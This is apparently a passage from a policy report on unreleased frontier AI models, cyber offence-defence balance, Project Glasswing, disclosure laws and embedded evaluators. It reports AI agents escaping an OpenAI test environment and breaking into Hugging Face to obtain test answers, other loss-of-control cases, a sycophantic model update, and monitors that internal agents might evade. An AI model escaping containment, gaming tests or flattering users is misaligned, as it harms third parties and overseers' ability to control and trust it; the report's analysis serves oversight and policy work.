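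He is also optimistic about computer security in the long run, because software makers can use AI to find flaws in their programs before releasing them. He wants people to have their own AI that checks what they read, to protect them against manipulation. It could be slightly weaker than the AI trying to persuade them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, and that such people won't fall far behind it. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world, and think people can stop a capable system from gaining much power through measures such as audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns and giving each system only the permissions it needs. They also want to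 avoid concentrating power in one company, and expect AI to take over AI research gradually.

Both cases are conditional. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets "very far ahead". On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he compared developers to horses in a race and doubted that they would stay within sight of each other if one made a sudden leap. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor later acknowledged that their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI. Their original essay also leaves out military AI.

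### Which premises hidden models weaken

Hidden models weaken the evidence that developers have similar capabilities, because that evidence comes almost entirely from released models. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models were about equally good at repairing real software, but Anthropic's staff already had Mythos Preview, which was much better. The two companies may still have been close, since OpenAI could have had an equally good internal model, but nobody could tell from the public scores.

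Hidden capability affects defenders' access more directly. During the release lag, most defenders don't have the strongest model, and better measurement wouldn't change that. How much this matters depends on the attacker. An ordinary criminal has to use public products or open-weight models, as most defenders do, so a model that stays inside a company makes neither side stronger. But a spy who steals that model gets the internal frontier, a developer that misuses its own model already has it, and a rogue internal model is at or near it. These are the attackers that could most plausibly overpower everyone else, and public products help least against them.

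People dispute whether near-equal systems can stop one another, but hidden capability doesn't bear on that question. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI would design the new defences, and that in the forecast all the best AIs belong to one coalition. Those AIs could leave out defences that might stop them, or produce bad versions. This would be a problem even if every model were public.

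### Rivals have hidden models too

Several companies have unreleased models. When outsiders calculate which company is ahead, equal release lags cancel out and unequal lags partly do. But this only helps to keep developers close to one another, and doesn't give a hospital or a government a stronger model.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose *n* developers sell equally good products, and each has an internal model between one and six months ahead of its product, with every value in that range equally likely and independent of the others. On average,

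best internal model's lead over the next best = 5 / (n + 1) months

best internal model's margin over the products on sale = 1 + 5n / (n + 1) months

As the number of developers grows, the best internal model's lead over its nearest rival shrinks, but its lead over released products grows. With two developers, it is 1.7 months ahead of its nearest rival and 4.3 months ahead of released products. With four, it is one month ahead of its nearest rival and five months ahead of released products.

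A rival company's internal model can protect outsiders only if the company uses it on their behalf. The company might do this if it noticed an attack in time, had computing power to spare and was willing to reveal what its model could do, but it might prefer to protect only itself.

Staff movement and leaks also help to keep developers close in capability. Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, as two of LaMDA's creators did when they left Google, but a competitor still needs chips and time to turn those ideas into a working model. Leaks mostly benefit people who can train frontier models, and a bank's security team, for example, can't do much with a rumour about a new training method.

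In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was probably closer, given the large jump in cyber capability that came with GPT-5.5 in April. A company has some reason to overestimate its lead, but even a lead of a few months is a problem for defenders if only the leader's chosen partners can use the model.

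### Project Glasswing

Anthropic responded to this problem by letting defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything like it. It announced the programme, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* page names the launch partners as Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

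By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

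Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% deserved one of those ratings. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 such flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

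By November the backlog was much larger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings. Its public register listed 7,349 of them, and Garrity counted 5,276 as valid after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports. Of those, maintainers had publicly fixed 217, Anthropic had reported 4,866 that were still open, and it had not yet reported the other 193.

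At 217 fixes in seven months, or 31 a month, maintainers would need about 13 years to fix the 4,866 open flaws. That estimate is almost certainly too pessimistic, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it, many reports were recent, and others were probably wrong or trivial. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 described no vulnerability. But the recent pace was slower, with only 15 new fixes in the register between September and November.

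Garrity's figures don't show that Glasswing failed, because the register covers open-source scans and not the partners' own code. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than the register shows for all the open-source projects. Businesses can also patch flaws much faster than volunteers. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, business customers used Opus 4.7, a model they could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. For many defenders, staff who can check and install repairs are probably scarcer than access to the newest model.

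Some organisations that one would expect to get access early were left out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April the US cyber defence agency, CISA, which helps to protect banks and power plants, didn't have Mythos Preview, although the National Security Agency did. S&P Global reported that JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the initial group. A vice chair of the US Federal Reserve said that banks of all sizes were worried about access, and the governor of the Bank of England said at the end of May that British banks still didn't have it, according to GARP (2026), a risk managers' association.

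European governments had less access. AISI in Britain tested the model in April, but a Politico survey of eight agencies in continental Europe found widespread frustration at their lack of access, according to Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party*. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including ones in power, water and healthcare, which the first group had barely covered. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was to be among them, according to CPO Magazine. After the US government issued its export control directive, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept their access, but ENISA learned that it wouldn't get any, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.

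Restricted access can give some defenders the tools first, mainly large organisations that maintain their own software. Others benefit when they install the resulting fixes. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but its two rounds of access covered about 200.

Early access is also a poor safeguard against the developer that grants it. Glasswing improves defence against outsiders, but if Anthropic or a rogue version of its model were the attacker, the partners would be relying on a model that Anthropic ran and could withdraw.

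### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to defend itself against AI systems it couldn't buy. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models internally when their agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. All of them refused fewer requests than models available to customers do. The agents seem to have been looking for the answers to their test, which they expected to find there.

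The agents got into part of Hugging Face's systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its own software, which uses language models to separate serious warnings from routine ones, helped detect the intrusion. Staff removed the agents, closed the security hole they had used, rebuilt affected machines and replaced credentials. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

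To work out what had happened, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack material. The company then switched to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would normally have taken.

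GLM-5.2 was clearly weaker than the attackers. In AISI's short cyber tests, it had done about as well as American models from February, while GPT-5.6 was ready in June and the prototype was stronger still. So the defender used a model at least four months behind the strongest attacker, and it was good enough for this job. Reading records of an attack is easier than carrying one out, and the defender could also see its own systems from inside.

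The case gives some hope that weaker systems can detect and contain stronger ones. But the weaker systems did so only after the agents had got in, and OpenAI reports that the agents obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. The agents also had a narrow goal. Agents trying to destroy data or stay hidden for months might have been much harder to deal with.

The safeguards on public products mattered at least as much as the release lag. Hugging Face could have paid for stronger models than GLM-5.2, but their safeguards blocked the work. A defender's disadvantage is the difference between the attacker's model and the best model the defender can use for the work, which may be much larger than the capability gap. OpenAI let Hugging Face into its trusted access programme only after the break-in. SANS, a security training organisation, concludes that asking a provider for an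 exception during an attack is no substitute for having a tested model ready.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called afterwards for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company makes its money from openly shared models, so he had an interest in saying this anyway, but the experience did support his view.

### Does a model matter if nobody uses it outside?

The remaining reply to the worry is that a capability can't upset any balance while it sits unused inside a company. Security statistics from 2026 give this some support, because the number of known flaws has grown far faster than the number of known attacks. Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, after averaging about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Of roughly 95,000 flaws that received an official number during the year, only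 about 200 reached CISA's list of those that attackers are known to use. Garrity said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws wasn't growing from year to year.

Attackers don't need every flaw they find, so finding many more flaws may not greatly increase harm. Many would rather use a stolen password. But the statistics mostly cover attackers who don't have the strongest internal models, so they are weak evidence of what those models would do outside the companies that built them. They also leave out attacks nobody has noticed. A suspected Chinese espionage group had been using a flaw in VMware's vCenter, a system for managing company servers, for more than two months before the maker issued a fix, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

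The break-in at Hugging Face is a more direct counterexample. OpenAI had no plan to release the prototype or use it outside the company, but it still reached another company's systems. Agents with network access and a goal don't always stay within the limits their developer intends. An internal model can also change the balance legitimately, by speeding up research on the next model, even if it never interacts with anyone outside the company.

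### How large a lead would break the balance

A hidden lead becomes dangerous when it is too large for a field's defences to withstand. The table gives rough judgements of the lead, in months of ordinary progress, at which each kind of defence would probably fail.

| What defenders are trying to do | What they rely on | Advantage at which they would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep intruders out of one network | Finding and fixing flaws first | Six months or less |
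| Detect and contain intruders | Records, alerts, backups, trained staff | More than four months, perhaps much more |
| Protect many countries at once | Different systems under separate control | Perhaps several years |
| Stop an engineered epidemic | Filters, tests and treatments already in place | None, if these aren't in place |

The estimate for keeping intruders out is based mainly on Mythos Preview, which was about six months ahead of Opus 4.6 and sometimes completed AISI's simulated network attack, which the older model never did. Similarly, at Mozilla, defenders with Opus 4.6 would have missed most of the flaws that an attacker with Mythos Preview could find. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a six-month lead might not be enough against a well-run company, but it would be enough against many others.

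This advantage narrows if public models rediscover the flaws an internal model has found, because defenders can then fix them without access to the internal model. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have noticed that when an AI tool finds a flaw, a different researcher sometimes finds the same one later. However, a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Google has found at least one operation that turns new patches into working attacks without human help. Defenders then have to install a patch before the attackers' AI can turn it into an attack, and those who are too slow are exposed even if both sides have equally good models.

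*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict, some helping attackers and others helping defenders, and concludes that no single answer covers them all. For example, AI's effect on keeping intruders out can differ from its effect on containing them. Backups and separate networks work much the same whichever model the attacker has, and fake passwords can expose even a very capable agent.

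Taking control of many countries is much harder than breaking into one network, if the countries' defences differ. If a system has a 90% chance of defeating each of ten countries' defences, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. To get that chance above 90%, it would need to beat each country about 99% of the time. If all ten use the same supplier's software, one flaw could be enough to defeat them all, and the chance stays at 90%. This is why Buterin wants local control of physical security and more variety in the systems that people depend on. A lead of several years could overcome even that variety, though nobody has the evidence to calculate a precise figure.

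Biology is different because the defences are physical. If it takes five years to fit good air filters in public buildings, it hardly matters whether the attacker's model is one month ahead or six. An attacker could succeed before the filters are in place with a model no better than the defenders' own, while afterwards even a large lead might not be enough to start an epidemic. Hidden capability still does harm, because governments that judge the danger by public models may start building too late. Buterin accepts that many of his countermeasures are unrealistic to deploy soon, and he expects them to become practical only if AI also speeds up manufacturing and construction.

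Nobody has a good basis for quantifying how much a lead in AI would help with persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, even a long lead would add little persuasive power. Buterin takes the danger more seriously, but thinks protecting the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the decisions may be enough. They would need an assistant only slightly weaker than the persuader, which they might not have during a long release lag.

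## What outsiders can learn about internal models

A government or a bank that wants to prepare for models it can't use has to rely on whatever information gets out of the companies. The table lists the main sources, with one dated example of each.

| Source | What outsiders learn | Delay in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Company risk report | Which unreleased models staff use, what for, and some scores | Anthropic's report of 14 August 2026 covers events only to 15 July, 30 days earlier |
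| System card | Detailed test results for one model | Six weeks after staff got Mythos Preview |
| Research result | The best a model has done on one problem | About six weeks after Alpöge began work on the Riemann hypothesis |
| Leak | That a model exists, and what insiders think of it | About a month after staff got Mythos Preview |
| Incident report | What a model did when the controls on it failed | About a week after the Hugging Face break-in |
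| Outside testers' report | Independent findings, minus anything the company removed | Nine weeks after METR's test period ended |

Risk reports are the only regular source on models a company doesn't intend to sell. The public first learned of Model 2 from Anthropic's August report. Staff used the model for programming and for producing data, according to Axios. But Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September, so the report was soon out of date on the company's strongest model.

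Leaks can come earlier but are less reliable. The Decoder reported that drafts about Mythos leaked in March 2026 described it as far ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities. AISI's tests broadly supported this in April, but readers in March had only Anthropic's unfinished announcement. Anonymous sources have a similar weakness. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited one source who said that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. This suggested that Anthropic's true lead was short, but the source gave no name, score or date for the OpenAI model.

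Incidents can reveal models that a company had no plans to mention. OpenAI might never have told the public about its research prototype if the agents hadn't broken into Hugging Face. The company can also learn of an incident late. California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it discovered the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also mentions more than 80 cases in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

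Among outsiders, testers often know the most about internal models, but they can't always tell the public straight away. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview for the last three weeks of that period, so METR may have been studying it before the model's name leaked. METR published the report on 19 May.

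### Why testing just before release comes too late

In January 2025, when most companies' safety policies centred on tests shortly before release, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that such tests come too late. They suit products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but a powerful model can harm other people before its release. Spies or criminals could steal it, and employees could secretly misuse it. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company.

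Theft is the hardest of these dangers to reverse. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by taking the product offline, and stop employees from misusing it by ending internal use. But thieves can steal the model's weights for as long as the company keeps them.

METR therefore wanted companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to test it for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asked for better security, closer monitoring of internal use and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It still considered testing before release necessary because this can prevent customers from causing harm.

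The Hugging Face break-in strongly supports this argument. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model couldn't have prevented an incident that happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the rules and monitoring around a model, which outsiders can't judge by testing the model alone. But the break-in also complicates METR's advice, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was testing their cyber abilities, and earlier tests can be dangerous if the company can't contain the model.

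Companies differ a lot in whether outside safety tests finish before they deploy a model broadly inside the company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One company said the tests finished before deployment, and another said they finished afterwards. A third said it had completed only some of them beforehand, including those for scheming and cyber attacks.

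Their rules for internal use differed just as much. One company had no formal risk management requirements for internal use, while another required the same effort as for external deployment. At least one kept logs of all internal use for 30 days or more, and investigators would need those logs after an incident. OpenAI replied that any model at its Critical level would need extra safeguards during development, even if it was never released, and that it had no such model yet. GPT-6 Astra has since reached that level. All of these answers come from the companies themselves.

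### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. Developers must also review their risk assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally".

Every quarter, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of risks from internal use. Officials may pass reports on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies.

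The duty to publish a report on a model starts only when the developer makes that model available to a third party. Giving Mythos Preview to about 50 partners presumably met this condition, but letting staff use Model 2 didn't.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must state whether the incident involved internal use. The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents.

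**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has nearly identical rules on internal use. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which compares the laws as they stood in January 2026, the main differences are a 72-hour deadline for most incidents and a duty to register with the state's Department of Financial Services. The act has no equivalent whistleblower protection, and it applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

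**The EU's code of practice** for general-purpose AI requires signatories to manage serious risks throughout a model's life. They must give regulators a general description of their safety procedures and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They must submit a detailed report on the model's capabilities and test results only when they place it on the market. Charnock and colleagues note that this report must also explain how the model has helped to develop or test other models. Regulators may therefore learn about internal use only after it has shaped the next model.

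Some purely internal models may count as "on the market" too. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and one of the Act's introductory notes suggests treating a model inside such a system as if the company had placed it on the market. No court has yet tested this reading, but if courts accept it, many internal models would need a detailed report, at least those used in the EU.

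None of these rules requires a company to publish the scores of a model that only its staff use. The confidential summaries may also tell officials little. In the November lawsuit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote that OpenAI's lack of transparency left the true extent of its violations unknown, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta has a reason to portray OpenAI as secretive, and the company says its response to the incident has been extensive and transparent. But he could hardly have made that complaint if the quarterly summaries had given the state a clear picture. His two claims rest on much older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

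### Three weaknesses in these rules

Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses that run through these rules and a federal bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensive" internal use, so their scope is unclear. For example, Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Opus 4.6 for provisional use, and the text of neither law establishes at what point that use became extensive. The federal bill has a bigger gap, because its main penalty is a ban on deploying a model, and it defines deployment as letting the model out of the developer's custody. The ban would not apply to a company that kept its best model for itself.

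Periodic checks also suit finished products better than internal models, which companies can change at any time. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it on new data and connects it to more tools every day in February. By March the model could be much more capable, but if each change was too small to count under the company's own criteria, the company wouldn't have to report anything until the next quarterly summary. At the current pace, models can improve a lot in a quarter. The length of task a model can complete grows about 1.7 times between quarterly reports if it doubles every four months, and about 2.8 times if it doubles every two.

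The third weakness is that regulators often need to know about a model before they can ask about it. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. New York's register will list the large developers, but not the models they use internally. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

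Better rules could depend on how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. These rules would fit the risk fairly well, but officials would have to trust the company's description of that use. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, though it might catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

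### What companies could report

SB 53 and the EU code leave open exactly what companies should disclose about internal models. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of information:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research skills, and how much of the company's computing for running models goes to them.
- **Usage:** what the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work people review.
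- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** who can use the models, which uses the company forbids, and what it will do if a model behaves badly.

The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. The public would get a general summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

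Charnock and colleagues identify four disclosures they think would do the most good with little downside. Three concern safety: which behaviours the company watches for, what safeguards it has, and how many changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The fourth is how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, which outsiders need to know to estimate the capability gap.

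Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, have written a single standard for risk reports that would satisfy the Californian, New York and EU rules. A company would write a report whenever it started using a "substantially more capable or riskier" model internally, and would usually cover only its most capable or riskiest model. These reports would be better timed than quarterly ones, but "substantially" is almost as vague as "extensively". Anthropic could have argued that Model 2 didn't qualify because it was only slightly ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's capability index.

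Readers also have to trust the company's account unless someone can check it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read five passages that the public version left out and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR expected them to appear in the public version too. Charnock and colleagues also describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A written description of the monitoring would probably not have revealed them.

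### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies had started by the end of November.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work, and the two companies already have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR is a more convincing choice because it doesn't take payment from AI companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that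 METR would publish its results.

The companies and evaluators also argued about who would control publication. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but didn't seek to approve the full text.

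In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about talking to evaluators.

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

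- Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, to study whether models try to undermine human control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and is expected to test its monitoring.
- Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and correct training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

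The agreements give evaluators some independence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that Apollo has the right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

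But this is far less than the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but likewise thinks that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

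Embedded evaluators can tell the public about models that a company never releases. METR's November report on Anthropic's research speed, for example, drew on data about unreleased models, and readers at least knew that Anthropic had removed some of the evidence. The work at OpenAI will probably reveal less about the capability gap, because none of the four assignments is to measure how much stronger OpenAI's internal models are than its products. All four concern how models behave and whether OpenAI can control or understand them.

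### What disclosure costs, and which would help most

Companies have some good reasons not to disclose everything. If a company revealed that it had started a large training run, rivals would know about the resulting model months before its release. Details of how it monitors internal models could help a thief, or a model trying to avoid detection. Even knowing that a model exists may help thieves decide what to steal, so secrecy adds some security, as METR acknowledges.

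Disclosure could also speed up the race between companies. If a company learned that a rival had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, it might do the same. A duty to publish bad findings could also discourage companies from looking for them. Confidential reports to regulators or evaluators would avoid most of these problems. Delaying publication by a few weeks would also make the information less useful to rivals.

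Secrecy doesn't prevent racing, because companies also react to rumours. The sources who told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had "far more powerful" unreleased models gave rivals a reason to hurry without telling them how far behind they were. A modest published figure, such as the one for Model 2, could alarm rivals less than a rumour like that.

The easiest useful disclosure would be the date when staff first used each released model. Companies could publish it once the model was on sale, so it would do little to help rivals. But it would always come late, and it would never cover models that a company doesn't sell, such as Model 2.

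Estimates of the capability gap would improve most if companies regularly published a comparison between their strongest model in internal use and their best product. Each company would run both models on the same general tests, without safeguards and with the same amount of computing, and state the date to which the results apply. Anthropic came close to this with Model 2, so it is possible. The comparison would show rivals how much progress a company had made without showing them how to repeat it.

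Outsiders can calculate only a minimum for the capability gap unless all the main developers report on their internal models. Suppose the best product on sale scores 160. If Company A's product scores 158 and it reports an internal model four points better, the internal frontier is at least 162 and the gap is at least two points. If Company B's product scores 159 and it then reports an internal model six points better, the minimum gap rises to five points. A third company that reports nothing may have an even better model.

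The figure would also have to be recent. If a company published it every 90 days with the same 30-day delay as Anthropic's August report, the latest figure would be 30 to 120 days old. Customers got a model about as good as Model 2 within about seven weeks, so an old figure could describe a gap that had already closed. A better schedule would be to publish a new figure within a month whenever a stronger model entered internal use.

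Companies would need a common scale too, since their own indices aren't directly comparable and many tests have become too easy. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, could help because it doesn't reach a maximum score as an exam does. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI published figures in November on its models' perplexity over time. But perplexity is comparable only if companies use the same text and method, and it mostly misses what a model gains in post-training.

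METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could run the same tests at each and check the figures. It might need separate teams, because one proposal in the October negotiations would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

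## Reasons for holding a strong model back and for releasing it

Even if outsiders knew exactly how strong a company's internal models were, the company would still decide whether to sell them. It has commercial reasons both to sell them and to hold them back, and those reasons don't necessarily match what is good for everyone else.

### Why developers hold models back

The reason companies give most often is unfinished safety work, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its unauthorised behaviour.

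Cost also matters, because a very large model occupies many chips for every customer it serves. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it charged software developers 30 times as much for input as for GPT-4o, and within two months it announced it would stop offering them the model. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that a company without suitable hardware can sell such a model only by restricting demand, probably with rate limits or higher prices. Better chips ease this problem, so cost is more likely to delay a model's release than to keep it internal for good.

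A company may also hold a model back because it fears that rivals will train their own models on the model's outputs. Anthropic built classifiers into Fable 5 to block this, but rivals can't collect any outputs from a model they can't use.

The last reason to hold a model back is the advantage it gives a company in research. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, asked why a company would give competitors the tools that speed up its own work. Their example was "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and kept for its own engineers. By September 2026, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. That figure measures the amount of work and is weak evidence of its value. OpenAI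 had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, so the advantage wasn't yet large enough to stop it selling strong models.

### Why they release them

Anthropic's treatment of its Mythos models shows that revenue is a strong reason to release a model. The company kept Mythos Preview off the market in April 2026, but two months later it was selling Fable 5, a model of about the same class with the most dangerous uses blocked. Blocking some uses costs far less revenue than withholding the whole model.

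Competition adds to the pressure to release. On 12 October Meta launched a family of models that it says can compete at the frontier. In *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, Fried (2026) calls them an important test of the company's AI investments. An internal model can't serve as that kind of test because customers and shareholders can't see it.

OpenAI and Anthropic spent the money they raised from investors mainly on more computing power, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internal models, which puts OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic's at $380 billion in February. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.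 On the day Mills published her report, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time in early trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. One morning's trading proves little, but shareholders have an obvious reason to object if a company may be unable to sell its best models.

The need to recruit and keep staff used to favour release, and two of LaMDA's creators left Google after it refused to open the chatbot to the public. It is now a reason both to release models and to hold them back. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) includes the researcher Jacob Coxon's September 2026 announcement that he was leaving Anthropic among other warnings from inside the industry. But staff also benefit from a high valuation. In October 2025 about 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares for $6.6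 billion, an average of $11 million each. A company that gave up most of its sales would have trouble matching those payouts.

Finally, releasing a model lets a company learn from users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people and agree with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI's own tests had looked good, but users noticed the fault within days, and the company withdrew the update.

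### Should the gap be expected to widen?

In 2026, the research advantage of holding a strong model back probably grew more than any other reason for or against release. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. A speedup that large makes the best internal model much more valuable to its owner than it was a year earlier. Safety problems have also become a stronger reason for delay, now that models have broken into other companies' systems. The pressure to release has grown too, because investors expect more and Meta has joined the competition near the frontier.

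A company can satisfy most of the pressure to release a strong model without selling its best one, because it only needs a product slightly better than its rivals'. Competition therefore limits how far the public frontier can fall behind the second-best developer, but it does little to make the leader release anything stronger.

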